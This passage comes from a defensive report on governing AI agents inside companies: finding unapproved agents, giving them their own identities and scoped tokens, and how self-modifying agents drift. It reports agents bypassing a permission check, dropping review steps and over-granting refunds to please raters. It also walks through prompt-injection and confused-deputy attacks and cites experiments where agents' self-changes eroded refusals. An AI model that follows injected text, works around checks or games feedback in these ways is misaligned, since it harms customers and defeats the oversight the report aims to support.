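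The timing problem would be worse in ordinary use. The test scanned each agent within seconds of its start, but the detector normally runs once an hour. If a provider uses a shared delivery network, the detector can recognise the connection only while Windows has the address lookup cached. In the experiments, the lookup stayed cached for at most 295 seconds, even though the agents stayed connected. Hourly scans would therefore have at most about a 1 in 12 chance (5 minutes out of 60) of recognising a home-made agent that starts at a random moment and keeps one such connection open. Known products are easier to recognise because their files stay on the disk.

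Continuous recording should reduce this problem. Microsoft's Sysmon, for instance, can log each process, connection and address lookup as it happens, and a company could search the log for programs that looked up a model provider and then started a shell. Canale and Soulis suggest this but didn't test it. Continuous recording would produce far more data to store and search than hourly scans, which took about 0.15 seconds each.

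The test had too few cases to give reliable detection rates. Finding 12 of 12 agents is consistent with a true rate anywhere from 74% to 100%, and the range for the any-process rule is 52% to 98%. The test does show which kinds of agent each method misses, and those gaps should guide the rest of the search.

### Code and configuration files

Searching files can turn up agents that aren't running. In source code, the useful signs are the addresses of model providers, the software packages developers use to call their models, and settings that redirect an agent to another provider. A company can search its shared repositories centrally, but it needs software on employees' laptops to find scripts that people never share.

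Searching configuration files in both project folders and user profiles reveals many MCP servers. In the conference talk *Shadow AI*, Sochowski also points to instruction files such as AGENTS.md and CLAUDE.md, plain-text files that shape an agent's behaviour and have no installer. A search should record where these files are, because anyone who later reviews an agent's changes to itself will need to know what they contained.

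Microsoft's feature and Agent Detector both find MCP servers by reading configuration files. Obsidian Security's *MCP Server Discovery* (2026) therefore goes too far in arguing that shadow MCP servers appear only at runtime and never in these files. But a configuration file shows only what an agent could start. It may include a server that nobody has used for a year, and it omits any address the model chose while working. The company therefore also needs runtime records, which show the connections agents actually made.

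The search can create a risk if it copies the passwords and keys it finds into a report. Agent Detector records the name of a setting that holds an API key but never the key itself, and a company writing its own search should do the same.

### Comparing telemetry with the register

The company now has several overlapping lists. The register should combine them so that the same agent doesn't appear as an OAuth grant in one place and a laptop program in another. The Australian Signals Directorate advises regularly comparing the register with the agents actually running, which works only if each entry has enough detail to match against a log.

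The table shows an entry for the coding agent in the invented returns-service example, whose "support-db" server gave it access to customer records.

| Field | Example entry | Where the information comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Agent and location | Coding agent on four developers' laptops | Device inspection |
| Owner | Head of the returns team | Staff |
| Purpose | Fixing bugs in the returns service | Staff |
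| Approval | Agent approved in May; "support-db" never reviewed | Security team |
| Data connections | Code repository, customer-support database, model provider | Configuration files and network logs |
| Credentials | Developers' own accounts; one shared database account | Configuration files and account records |
| Effective access | All customer records, including home addresses | Permissions in the database itself |
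| Actions | Edits code, runs commands, queries the database | Tool list and permissions |
| Persistent state | Project instructions and saved memories, with their locations | File search |
| How to stop it | One person who can end the task and one who can revoke the database account | Staff and system administrators |
| Discovery | Found through a project file; first seen 3 June, last seen 9 November | Telemetry |

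Obsidian Security recommends recording what a connection can reach today instead of what its configuration lists. In the example, the configuration contains only the name "support-db", and someone has to check the database to learn that the account can read home addresses. Obsidian also recommends recording when the connection was first and last observed, because an undated entry could describe either a busy agent or an abandoned file.

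*AI Trust OS* (Bandara, Gunaratna and colleagues, 2026) proposes filling the register automatically. The system reads traces (detailed records of calls to models) from monitoring services such as LangSmith and Datadog. If a trace comes from a system that isn't in the register, the software creates an entry, marks it as awaiting review, and prompts an administrator to assign an owner and a level of risk. The company therefore doesn't have to rely on developers to report their own agents. But the new entry has no owner, purpose or approval, so someone still has to act before the agent is under control.

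Traces exist only where a developer has set up tracing, and an analyst's forgotten script probably sends none. Bandara and colleagues' test gives little support for their claim that their approach eliminates unknown AI systems. They ran it once, in April 2026, on a single workspace called "Acme Financial Services", a name that suggests a demonstration. They found one production model that had no owner and was missing from the register, but they found it through an inventory of models on Amazon's Bedrock service, not through traces. The model was a classifier, which sorts inputs into categories, so it was not clearly an agent.

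The software also found 43 email addresses and 112 patterns that looked like full names in 2,847 traces, all stored unredacted. A company's monitoring records can therefore hold sensitive data themselves. The finding is hard to reconcile with the statement by Bandara and colleagues that their system never takes in prompts or personal information.

### Asking staff

Employees know what an agent is for, and logs don't record this. LMG Security's *Shadow Agents* suggests asking "what AI tools are you using to do your job?" instead of whether people use unauthorised ones. Employees can answer this without knowing the policy or admitting they broke it. The question should also cover scripts and scheduled tasks, since someone who wrote 40 lines of Python may not think of them as an AI tool. LMG Security adds that expense reports can reveal subscriptions that employees bought themselves.

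Employees' answers will be incomplete. Canale and Soulis cite a 2025 survey of 48,000 people in which 61% of employees had avoided revealing when they used AI. Some agents also have nobody to report them, because the employee who created them has left or because another agent wrote them without the employee knowing. Staff can explain what a search has found much better than they can replace the search, which is a reason to ask them last and show them the findings. A company with no security tools might still reasonably start by asking staff, because it costs almost nothing.

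### How quickly the list goes out of date

The growth model of Canale and Soulis gives a rough idea of what happens if a company searches once and then stops. In that model, each month every user of unapproved agents creates ρ items, a share φ of the existing items create σ more each, and a share δ of all items disappears. Once the number of users is constant at N, the total X can settle only where new items balance those that disappear, which gives

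X = ρN / (δ − σφ)

which makes sense only if δ is greater than σφ. With the illustrative values used earlier (ρ = 0.5 and σφ = 0.10), retiring 15% of items a month gives 0.5 / (0.15 − 0.10), which is where the figure of ten items per employee came from. This is still ten times the level in the comparison case without agents. If the company retires only 5%, the existing stock is multiplied by 1 − 0.05 + 0.10 = 1.05 each month. Growth eventually approaches 5% a month, which doubles the total about every 14 months.

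The two cases are hard to tell apart at first. Suppose every employee uses an unapproved agent from the start and no items exist yet. After six months, the company that retires 15% has about 2.6 items per employee and the company that retires 5% has 3.4. After two years, they have 7 and 22 respectively. A company would therefore learn little from a single count about which case it is in, and even a few months of counts might not be enough to tell.

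σ has not been measured, so these numbers are not forecasts. The model also treats an abandoned item as gone, but a forgotten script can keep running with its original credentials. Abandonment may therefore reduce the number of tools people use without reducing the number that can do harm.

The formula shows what a company could change. Good approved tools reduce the number of people who use unapproved ones (N). Limits on which MCP servers people and agents may install reduce the rates at which people (ρ) and agents (σ) create new items, and a policy on automations that call models reduces the agentic share (φ). Searching lets the company retire more items, which raises δ, but it doesn't directly change the other terms. The closer δ is to σφ, the more a small increase in δ helps. In the same illustration, raising δ from 12% to 15% cuts the eventual total from 25 items per employee to 10.

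### Informing users or blocking tools

When a search finds an unapproved agent, the company can tell the user about its policy or block the agent. Agent Detector only informs the user, through a notice that lists the detected tools and links to the company's AI policy. The user must tick a box to close it. Canale and Soulis argue that most people who use unapproved agents mean well and may not know that a policy exists. They also expect that blocking would drive people to personal devices, where the company can see even less.

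Some evidence supports this. The same source cites a model by Bello and Hastings in which prohibiting AI tools leaves about as much risk as the baseline measures do. An article by Okta, published by the Cloud Security Alliance, also puts visibility before restriction, and cites a 2025 Gartner survey in which 69% of organisations suspected or had evidence that employees were using prohibited public AI tools. Bans don't stop everyone, but neither source measures how many more people would have used the tools without a ban.

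Agent Detector's notice reappears at every hourly scan while the agent remains, so people will probably stop reading it. The record of acceptance doesn't prove that the user accepted the notice, because any program running under the user's account, including the agent, could have written that record. Canale and Soulis haven't tested whether the notice changes what people do.

The main argument for blocking is speed, because a notice may appear up to an hour after an agent starts, and the attacker who exported Cloudflare's support cases needed just over three minutes. In *Restrict third-party OAuth apps in Google Workspace while keeping Secureframe connected*, Price recommends preventing employees from granting outside applications broad access to company data, and calls this a strong defence against the kind of token theft that affected Vercel. The guide, from a compliance software vendor,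 tells administrators to approve Secureframe's own applications first, since its connections may otherwise break. Other tools that people depend on may break in the same way, so a company should list them before switching on the restriction.

Blocking agents is less likely to hide them from the company when it blocks OAuth grants than when it blocks programs on laptops. Google's *Access Evaluation log events* describes a log that records whether an application received access and which policies decided it. The company can therefore see what employees tried to connect and offer them an approved alternative. If it blocks a program on a laptop, the employee can move the work to a personal machine, which doesn't appear in the company's logs.

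It therefore makes sense to block by default both broad grants to unknown applications and any agent that can move money or export customer records, and to start with a notice for a coding assistant that can access little beyond its project. The response should depend more on the agent's access than on its brand. A company could also run the detector silently for a few weeks first, as Canale and Soulis suggest, to count its false alarms and finish the list of approved tools.

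Silent detection is a form of employee monitoring, and the law may restrict it. Agent Detector doesn't read prompts or files, but its hourly results together show when each person works with an agent. Canale and Soulis advise companies covered by the EU's data protection law to assume they need a formal impact assessment. In France, employers must tell staff about such a tool before it collects anything about them, and those with at least 50 employees must also consult the works council before introducing it.

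## Giving each agent an identity, an owner and limited permissions

An agent that a company decides to keep usually starts out with somebody else's credentials, because whoever set it up logged in as themselves or pasted in a key the team already had. The company can instead give the agent its own identity and task-scoped permission. An agent identity consists of credentials and records that distinguish the agent from its user and from other agents. Task-scoped permission limits the agent's access to what one task needs, for as long as the task lasts.

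### Why borrowed logins and shared keys fail

An agent that uses an employee's login has all of that employee's access, including parts the employee never uses. *Back to the Future*, a blog post by two identity specialists at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), warns that agents can try many routes to a goal, far faster than people, and may use forgotten credentials they find. The agent's actions are also recorded under the employee's name, which is a serious problem in finance and health care, where a company may have to prove who carried out a transaction.

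A shared API key doesn't identify who is using it, because it works for anyone who holds it. It also tends to give access to all of a service's functions. NIST adds that people often leave keys unprotected in configuration files and logs, which a coding agent may well read.

Giving the agent its own account can solve both problems, but the company can still be open to a "confused deputy" attack, in which someone gets a trusted program to do what they couldn't do themselves. The Australian Signals Directorate's guidance of May 2026 describes such an attack on a procurement agent. An attacker who has no right to edit contracts sends the agent carefully worded requests through a compromised tool. The contract system checks only whether the agent may edit contracts, not who requested the change. Other agents also rely on the procurement agent's output, so the error can spread.

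A little notation helps here. Let P(a) be the actions the agent's account allows, P(u) the actions the requester may take personally, and T the actions the task needs. A borrowed login allows everything in P(u). An account of the agent's own allows everything in P(a), whoever is asking. In a confused deputy attack, the requester gains the actions that are in P(a) but not in P(u). The company wants to allow only

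P(a) ∩ P(u) ∩ T

which are the actions that appear in all three sets.

Checking P(u) would have stopped the insider who asked a patching agent to clean up the firewall logs, because in that scenario the insider wasn't in the privileged IT group. It wouldn't stop a prompt injection hidden in an invoice, because the agent reads the invoice while working for an authorized clerk, which leaves T as the only limit.

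An agent's permissions are harder to define than its identity or owner. In the NIST concept paper *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) ask how to give an agent the least privilege it needs when nobody can fully predict its actions, but they leave the question open. OpenAI's approach is to start with narrow permissions. If a legitimate task needs more, the agent pauses and requests a new grant.

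### One payment from request to expiry

The Australian Signals Directorate and OpenAI recommend similar arrangements. For an invoice agent, with invented details, the steps might look like this.

1. The company names an owner. The head of accounts payable answers for the agent and has to agree before anyone extends its access.
2. The agent gets its own identity. When the harness starts, the company's identity system checks which program is running and where, then issues a certificate that lasts an hour. The company's other systems refuse any agent that isn't in the register.
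3. A request creates a task. A clerk asks the agent to pay invoice 4410. An authorisation server, which issues access tokens, creates a task token that links the clerk, the agent and the purpose.
4. The harness exchanges the task token for a narrower one that works only at the payment system.
5. The payment system checks the agent's authority. It verifies the token, then looks up whether the clerk may still pay invoices and whether this one is approved and unpaid.
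6. The authority expires. The server issues no more tokens for the finished task, and those already issued soon lapse.

| | Task token | Payment token |
|---|---|---|
| On behalf of | The clerk | The clerk |
| Used by | Invoice agent | Invoice agent |
| Accepted by | Authorisation server | Payment system |
| Allows | Requests for access to purchase orders, vendor records and payments | One payment of $1,860 to the supplier's recorded account |
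| Lasts | 30 minutes | 5 minutes |

Anyone who stole the payment token could do little with it except pay a bill the company owes. The task token is more valuable, so the server should accept it only from the agent that received it.

OpenAI advises keeping credentials out of the model's context. The harness, or a separate credential manager, can attach them after the model produces its tool request. Injected text then can't make the model reveal the credentials, though it may still make the model request a harmful action.

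The check in step 5 is needed even though the agent has already proved its identity. The Australian Signals Directorate describes a support agent that gets broad access at start-up and keeps relying on that initial approval. An attacker compromises a scheduling component from another supplier, and the agent goes on to call account-management functions that should have required a new check each time. The attacker then reaches the agents that handle billing and refunds. Checking every request takes some time and makes the agents dependent on the service that does the checking. If that service fails, the safe response is for the agents to stop.

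Short token lifetimes give only limited protection. The attacker who exported Cloudflare's support cases needed just over three minutes, so a five-minute token would have lasted long enough. Short-lived tokens would have made the preceding days of exploration harder, because the attacker would have needed new ones. Limiting the token to one support case would have helped much more.

### What workload identity and OAuth contribute

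Workload identity establishes which software is making a request. SPIFFE is one framework for issuing cryptographic identities to running programs. SPIRE, which implements SPIFFE, gathers evidence about a program before issuing its identity, so nobody has to store a password in the agent's settings. An invoice agent's certificate identifies the agent but doesn't show who asked it to make a payment.

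OAuth handles the delegation with tokens that can limit where a permission works and for how long. Many tokens still carry broad permissions, such as "read and write payments". NIST points to the extension Rich Authorization Requests, which allows more specific permissions. Another extension, DPoP, ties a token to a private key that the program must use with each request. DPoP would have hindered the attacker who used stolen Drift tokens, unless the attacker had also found the keys.

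| Part | What it does | State in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| OAuth 2.0 and SPIFFE | Delegation and workload identity | In use |
| Rich Authorization Requests and DPoP | Narrower permissions and protection against stolen tokens | Published extensions |
| OAuth 2.1 | Updates OAuth; MCP follows it | Draft in February |
| Identity Assertion JWT Authorization Grant | Lets a company's login system govern connections between applications | Emerging |
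| Transaction Tokens | Carry the original request's limits through a chain of services and agents | Emerging |
| WIMSE | Extends workload identity across several systems | Emerging |

The parts still being developed matter most when a task involves several systems or agents. If the invoice agent asks a second agent to check a supplier, the second agent should get less authority than the first, and the log should still lead back to the clerk. The Australian Signals Directorate wants every such delegation to have an expiry time and a record of who granted authority to whom, but vendors have not yet agreed on how to do this.

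*AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) proposes combining workload identity with OAuth and defines no new protocols. A working group at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards, has adopted the draft and replaced it with a successor called AIMS, according to the draft's IETF status page. *Do We Need New Protocols, or Better Architecture?* (Flanagan, 2026) compares AIMS with two independent, competing proposals that are both called AAuth, only one of which would extend OAuth. A company that builds its agents around any of these drafts may have to rebuild those agents.

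According to NIST, existing standards already allow short-lived tokens with narrow permissions and a single destination. NIST (2026) also finalised its guidelines on protecting tokens in September. *NIST and CISA finalize token security guidance for federal cloud systems* (Jadhav, 2026) reports that they cover issuing, verifying and revoking tokens.

The Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents* (2026) summarises comments that companies and standards groups sent to NIST, and finds broad support for unique credentials, limited authorisation and revocation at machine speed. Some commenters, such as Okta, sell products that provide these controls. Galluzzo's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (2026) reports that the concept paper by Booth and colleagues drew more than 600 formal responses. The concept paper proposes to study how to identify agents, authorise them, link them to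 users, log their actions and trace the origin of their data. It covers only agents inside a company, which can control both the agents and the systems they use, and leaves outside agents from untrusted sources for later.

Even inside a company, agents on laptops are difficult to govern because, as NIST observes, those running under a developer's local account are hard to manage from a central register. Running the agent in a container (a closed-off environment on the same machine) with its own credentials would separate it from the developer's account, but would be somewhat less convenient.

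The Coalition for Secure AI's *Agentic Identity and Access Control* (2026) goes further and proposes tying each agent's identity to evidence such as a signature of its current code and model. Systems would check this evidence at every critical operation, so an agent with altered code would lose its access. But a false note in the agent's memory would not change the signature, so checking the signature would not reveal it.

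Better identification of agents also affects employees. Flanagan (2026), in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, asks what it means for the people agents act for. A log that links every action to the person who requested it also records that person's working day in detail.

### Whether anyone authorised the renewal

Suppose that the document-signing subscription in OpenAI's invoice example costs $600 to renew, and that the agent may pay approved vendors up to $5,000.

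| Check | Invoice 4410 | Subscription renewal |
|---|---|---|
| Is the agent's credential valid? | Yes | Yes |
| Is the vendor approved? | Yes | Yes |
| Is the amount under the limit? | Yes | Yes |
| Does the payment settle an approved invoice? | Yes | No |
| Does it create a new commitment? | No | Yes |

A payment system that makes only the first three checks gets the same results for both payments, so it has to treat them alike. Lowering the limit wouldn't help, because the renewal costs less than the invoice. The credential identifies the agent and the limit caps the size of a payment, but neither is evidence that someone with the authority to sign contracts wanted another year of the subscription. The contract may also commit the company to more than the first $600.

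The payment token in the earlier example solves this by naming the invoice. The agent has no approved invoice for the renewal, so it can't get a token, and the request goes to the owner. Instructing the agent not to renew subscriptions is also worthwhile, but OpenAI regards instructions as guidance and relies on independent controls to contain agents.

The rule is weaker if the vendor emails a renewal invoice, because the agent then has a document that looks like any other bill. In that case, the check works only if approval depends on something the agent can't create, such as a purchase order from another department. Some contracts also renew automatically, so the company may already owe the money and paying may be correct. Somebody has to read the contract to find out, because the payment request won't include that information.

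### What an agent could still do

A company can compare designs for an agent by the agent's reachable surface (what it can access), effective blast radius (the harm it could still do despite the controls) and maximum completed effect (the most it can finish before someone else decides). The table compares designs for OpenAI's agent that reads customer cases and drafts replies. The company's 40,000 cases and the web tool for looking up product information are invented details.

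| Design | Reachable surface | Effective blast radius | Maximum completed effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent sends its own replies | All cases, email and any website | Disclosure of any case, and false promises to customers | Sending case records to an outsider |
| A person approves each reply | The same, but email only after approval | Disclosure of any case through the web tool | Sending case records to an outsider's website |
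| As above, but with one case at a time and no web tool | One case, and email after approval | Disclosure of that case if the reviewer misses it | Reading one case and drafting a reply |

On its own, having a reviewer approve the agent's replies barely improves the worst outcome. A customer's message might contain hidden text that leads the agent to look up another customer's phone number and then fetch a web address containing it. That request gives the number to the outsider who runs the website, but the reviewer sees only a polite draft about a late parcel and approves it.

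Even without an attack, the harness has already sent the records to the model's provider by the time the draft appears, and copies may remain in the agent's memory or logs. Rejecting the draft doesn't delete any of those copies. If the company doesn't want the agent to disclose a record, it should keep the agent from reading it where possible. Where it can't, it should restrict every route the agent could use to send the record out.

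OpenAI gives no formula for the blast radius and no evidence that estimates of it match the actual harm. An estimate will also omit any route nobody thought of. The terms are more useful for comparing two designs than for declaring one safe.

### Permissions that are risky together

It is reasonable for a support agent to read cases or fetch web pages, but the danger in the example comes from allowing both. OpenAI gives another risky combination, a shell and unrestricted network access. An agent with both can write a script that sends data anywhere, even if its email tool has strict limits. Many companies guard against fraud by having one employee add suppliers and another pay them, and an agent that can do both removes that safeguard.

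Data can combine in the same way. Booth and colleagues ask how to judge the sensitivity of information an agent has combined, and whether the user may see the result. For example, an employee may be allowed to see the executives' travel calendar and a list of new confidentiality agreements, but a summary that matches the two might reveal a planned merger. The formula P(a) ∩ P(u) ∩ T wouldn't catch this, because it tests each action separately.

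Reviewing every combination of tools by hand soon becomes impractical, since twelve tools make 66 pairs and thirty make 435, before counting longer chains. A company could instead label each tool by whether it reads sensitive data, takes in outside text, sends data out or changes something important, and review any agent whose tools combine these in a dangerous way. It would have to repeat the review when a tool gains new actions. OpenAI recommends blocking those actions until their owner has examined them.

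Dividing permissions among several agents can help. The Australian Signals Directorate suggests separate roles for agents that coordinate, read and act. But if the acting agent carries out whatever the reading agent passes on, an attacker who controls the reading agent can also control the acting agent. The acting agent's tools therefore need their own checks.

The division can also be between an agent and the system it works on. In another of OpenAI's examples, a developer asks a coding agent to fix a bug, but the repository contains text instructing the agent to install an unapproved package and switch off a security test. The agent can propose changes but can't merge them, and the repository's rules block the unsafe ones. The harmful change therefore doesn't reach production, though the agent may still waste time on it.

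### When a provider runs the agent

A provider that runs the agent's platform and harness usually secures the service and keeps each customer's data separate. It also has to protect any credentials it stores for customers. Each customer decides what its credentials allow, and OpenAI makes customers responsible for testing that those limits work.

Drift's customers couldn't have secured the cloud environment that held their tokens, but they could limit what each connection could read. A company can test its own controls fairly easily by asking the agent for a record outside its permissions, or by revoking a token and checking whether the agent's next request fails. For the provider's controls, it depends on evidence the provider is willing to supply, which is easier to negotiate before signing than after an incident.

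### Whether tight limits drive staff elsewhere

OpenAI acknowledges that people can turn to less governed tools when controls make legitimate work difficult. A developer who waits three days for a properly limited token may paste in a personal key instead, leaving the company without the limit or the record. NIST similarly says consumers will keep sharing passwords with agents unless the secure method is also easy. Neither source measures how often this happens. OpenAI also has a commercial interest in companies not restricting agents too heavily.

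The objection applies more to slow approval than to narrow permissions. A company could prepare standard sets of permissions for common tasks, such as fixing a bug in one repository, and issue them automatically within seconds. OpenAI recommends telling operators which limit blocked a task and what evidence would justify an exception. It also recommends extending an agent's access as the company gains evidence that the existing limits work. Asking the user to approve every extra step works less well, because people who see too many requests start to click "Allow" without reading them.

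An agent that can pay suppliers should need separate approval before it pays a new one, even if staff complain about the inconvenience. A company can reasonably accept wider permissions for an agent that only edits files in a test project if that keeps the agent in the register.

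## How agents change themselves and what has gone wrong in tests

An agent with its own identity and narrow permissions can still behave differently a few months after a company approves it. The agent may have saved notes about how to do its job, written itself a new tool, or dropped a step from its routine. None of this requires new permissions, so an access review would miss it.

### The four parts that can change

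Lin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems*, describe the state of an agent at step t as four parts:

θₜ = (Mₜ, Cₜ, Tₜ, Wₜ)

The workplace examples in the table are invented.

| Part | What it contains | Workplace example |
|---|---|---|
| M, the model | The weights, which are the numbers that training produces | A support model retrains itself every week on its own best-rated replies |
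| C, instructions and memory | Text that the harness gives the model, such as standing instructions, saved lessons and user profiles | An invoice agent saves the lesson that one supplier always rounds its totals |
| T, tools and skills | Functions and procedures that the agent can run | An agent that prepares sales reports writes a script to clean the data and runs it every Monday |
| W, the workflow and its controls | The code that sets the order of steps, including any checks | An agent stops sending drafts to a second agent for checking, because the second agent almost never objects |

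Each update follows the rule

θₜ₊₁ = f(θₜ, τₜ, rₜ)

where τₜ is the record of what the agent did and rₜ is the feedback, such as a customer's rating. The function f turns experience into changes, and in most systems the developers fix it in advance. In a few research systems f is itself part of W, so the agent can rewrite the procedure it uses to rewrite itself. Gong, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI*, call this recursive development. They distinguish it from persistent adaptation, in which the agent carries changes into later tasks but doesn't alter how it makes them. Companies are much more likely to encounter persistent adaptation.

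The distinction between C and T isn't clear-cut. Lin and colleagues put text in C and executable code in T, but a skill is often a text file that describes a procedure. If the file tells the model which commands to run, it has much the same effect as a script. *EvoAgent* (2026) describes a system in which a skill can't add new tool code but can name existing plugins, which become available when the skill loads. Editing a text file can therefore change which tools the agent can use.

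### Changes that look similar

Lin and colleagues count an agent as self-evolving only if feedback steers its changes towards better performance, the changes outlast the session, and the agent decides when and what to change without a person approving each step.

A supplier's model update isn't self-modification, because the agent has no part in changing the weights. An employee's edit to an agent's instructions doesn't count either, and neither does a design like EvoAgent's, in which agents can only propose changes to skills. A memory that stores every conversation doesn't count because nothing selects what is worth keeping. An agent that corrects its own draft before sending it hasn't modified itself unless it saves something for next time.

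These distinctions make sense for research, but a company shouldn't ignore whatever falls outside them. A false note about purchase orders can cause a wrong payment whether the agent chose it as a lesson or the harness saved it automatically. A supplier's update can also change an agent's behaviour overnight. The main reason to keep the categories apart is that the company needs to ask different people about them. The supplier can explain an update and the employee can explain an edit, but there may be nobody who can explain a change the agent made alone. (Whether any of these counts as a "substantial modification" in law is a separate question.)

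### Which agents do this today

The clearest documented case is Hermes, an open-source assistant developed by Nous Research. According to the *Skills System* page of its documentation, the agent uses a tool to save new skills, which need a person's approval only if the user has switched that setting on. Nous Research's *Curator* describes a background process that tracks how often the agent uses each skill, archives those it hasn't used for a long time, and periodically runs a model that proposes merging or repairing others. Without this process, the agent would accumulate dozens of near-duplicates. An employee who installs Hermes therefore has software that routinely changes its own skills.

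It is less clear which commercial office agents do the same. *Practice Makes Unsafe* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested skill learning in two commercial coding agents, Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, and two open-source assistants, Hermes and OpenClaw. But the researchers added learning methods from research to all four, and tested a built-in method only for Hermes. The results for Claude Code and Codex therefore show what can happen when someone adds skill learning to these products, not what the products do by default.

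A coding agent may be able to change itself without a learning feature. If it can edit every file in a project folder, it can also edit instruction files such as CLAUDE.md, unless the harness protects them.

Agents change their own weights and workflows mainly in research systems. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), a review of the field, finds that autonomy is "modest in practice" and that the part that changes itself is almost always a single sandboxed component. A company that buys an email-drafting agent shouldn't assume that the agent retrains its own model, or that experiments on systems that retrain themselves apply to it. The company should ask the supplier which of the four parts the agent can change, and whether a setting turns this off.

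### How harm arises without an attacker

*Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "misevolution" for cases in which an agent's changes to itself lead to unintended and sometimes harmful results. In one example, a support agent keeps a record of which actions earned high ratings. Customers who receive refunds tend to be pleased, so the record links refunds with success, and the agent eventually starts offering refunds to people who only asked a question. This happens without anyone giving the agent false information, because the ratings measure what customers like rather than what the company wants.

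Memory systems can lead an agent to apply a lesson from one task to many others. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) describes the usual mechanism, in which the agent saves interactions that earned good feedback to long-term memory, then retrieves the ones that most resemble a new task. Tasks with similar wording may still differ in ways that matter. For example, a manager might let an invoice agent skip a second check while the purchasing system is down for a week. If the agent saves only "second check not needed", its memory leaves out the reason for the exception.

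*Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 683 papers, argues more generally that legitimate information can become unsafe when an agent keeps it for longer, gives it more authority or applies it more widely than the original situation justified. A company therefore can't judge a saved lesson only by whether it was true when the agent saved it.

Capability creep is the gradual growth of an agent's abilities beyond the purpose the company approved it for. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (Roitman, 2026), a textbook, gives the example of a customer-service agent that writes itself a skill for sending bulk email. Suppose the company lets the agent send email to answer customers one at a time. After an outage, the agent writes a skill that sends the same apology to everyone affected, and it works well. A month later, the agent retrieves the skill while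 handling a question about prices and emails 40,000 customers an announcement that nobody at the company has read.

The agent's permission to send email covers every one of those messages. The company approved an agent that could make one bad mistake at a time, but a single mistake can now reach the whole customer list. A check on each action wouldn't catch this, because the harm comes from the number of messages. Someone has to limit that number or notice the skill.

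Roitman also warns of feedback loops from flawed self-evaluation. If an agent grades its own work and saves the methods it graded highly, a mistake in the grading affects later tasks. The agent then uses the same faulty grading to approve the work from those tasks.

### When a malicious input outlasts the session

Once a prompt injection has reached an agent's memory or skills, deleting the original document doesn't remove it, and the attacker needs no further access.

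Gong and colleagues compare two coding agents that find the same workaround for a permission check. One produces an unsafe answer and keeps nothing. The other saves the workaround as a skill, receives a high score for completing the task, and uses the skill again in later work, so the initial mistake becomes a continuing problem for the company.

The company may also find the incident harder to investigate. The agent wrote the skill, which is in the agent's own folder and may look like ordinary office automation. Unless the harness recorded what the agent was reading when it wrote the skill, investigators may be unable to trace it to the email or web page that prompted it.

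### The misevolution experiments of September 2025

Shao and colleagues tested all four kinds of change. For weights, memory and workflow, they compared a system before and after it changed itself. "Refusals" in the table are refusals to write malicious software, measured on a benchmark with 160 requests for it.

| What changed | System | Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Absolute-Zero, on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 coding model | Refusals | 31.3% | 0.6% |
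| Weights | SEAgent, which operates a computer | Unsafe actions completed | 39.5% | 55.3% |
| Memory | SE-Agent, on Qwen3-Coder-480B | Refusals | 99.4% | 54.4% |
| Workflow | AFlow, on Qwen2.5-72B | Refusals | 36.3% | 5.6% |

**Weights.** In Absolute-Zero, one model alternates between setting itself coding tasks and solving them. Shao and colleagues tested four such models, with 7 or 14 billion parameters. On HarmBench, a set of 400 harmful requests, the share of safe responses fell by 4.5 to 7.8 percentage points. Safety declined gradually during training, even though the data the models generated contained nothing explicitly harmful. Earlier research had found that ordinary fine-tuning can also weaken a model's safety training, so comparing each model only with the version before this training doesn't show that choosing its own tasks made the problem worse.

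After training, SEAgent completed unsafe actions in 71.4% of the tests with phishing websites, up from 18.2%, but its rate in the CAPTCHA tests fell from 44.4% to 12.5%. The ten scenarios included only 140 tests in total, so a few cases could change these percentages a lot.

**Memory.** SE-Agent worked through 50 programming problems in three rounds and drew strategies from them. With those strategies in its prompt, the model's refusal rate fell by 45 percentage points, which Shao and colleagues call a 45% reduction. The share of requests in which it successfully produced malicious code rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. In another quarter of cases, it neither refused nor succeeded.

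However, the comparison changed the prompt as well as the memories. The earlier prompt only described the model as a helpful coding assistant. The later prompt also included an instruction to learn from earlier successes and use them to complete the task. That instruction alone might have reduced refusals.

A second memory test used 40 cases from sales, customer service, medicine and finance. Shao and colleagues wrote the agent's past experiences by hand so that earlier successes pointed towards an inappropriate action. Across seven models, the agents took such an action in 71.8% of cases on average. In one case, a medical agent reassured a user who had been shot and suggested deep breathing. The rate without memories was zero. However, the judging model had to decide whether the agent's *memory* had led it to an inappropriate decision, so zero was almost guaranteed if Shao and colleagues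 used the same question for agents without memories.

Shao and colleagues also let a customer-service agent build memory over 100 simulated conversations. Its behaviour stayed stable for about 50 rounds. It then granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating, and by round 60 had begun to favour refunds. This test is closer to real use than the hand-written cases, but it covers a single scenario, with ten test questions at each measurement. The evaluator prompt they published for these simulations gives high scores only to sales representatives who lie about a product. That prompt may not have been used for the refund result, but an agent that learns from such ratings is unlikely to improve.

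**Tools.** In each of 25 tests, an agent was given two similar tasks. The first was harmless and encouraged it to write a reusable tool, and the second had a security risk. Across eight models, the agents behaved unsafely in an average of 65.5% of the second tasks, from 56% for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 76% for GPT-4o. The paper's introduction gives the figure as "over 76%", which is higher than any model's result.

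In about half of the unsafe cases, the tool was vulnerable. In the rest, the tool was sound but the agent left out a check that the new task needed. In a separate example, an agent wrote a tool to remove names and phone numbers from customer records, then reused it on medical records. The tool left in ages and postal codes, which can be enough to identify a patient.

Shao and colleagues didn't compare these agents with ones that wrote new code for every task. Language models often write vulnerable code, so some of the 65.5% is probably unrelated to reuse. The agents' instructions also promised a reward for creating helpful tools.

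In another test, Shao and colleagues hid malicious code in popular software projects and asked agents to turn the projects into tools. The best of six models refused 7.28% of the 371 samples, and GPT-4o refused 0.27%. The instructions didn't mention security, so the test measured whether the agents would raise the problem unprompted.

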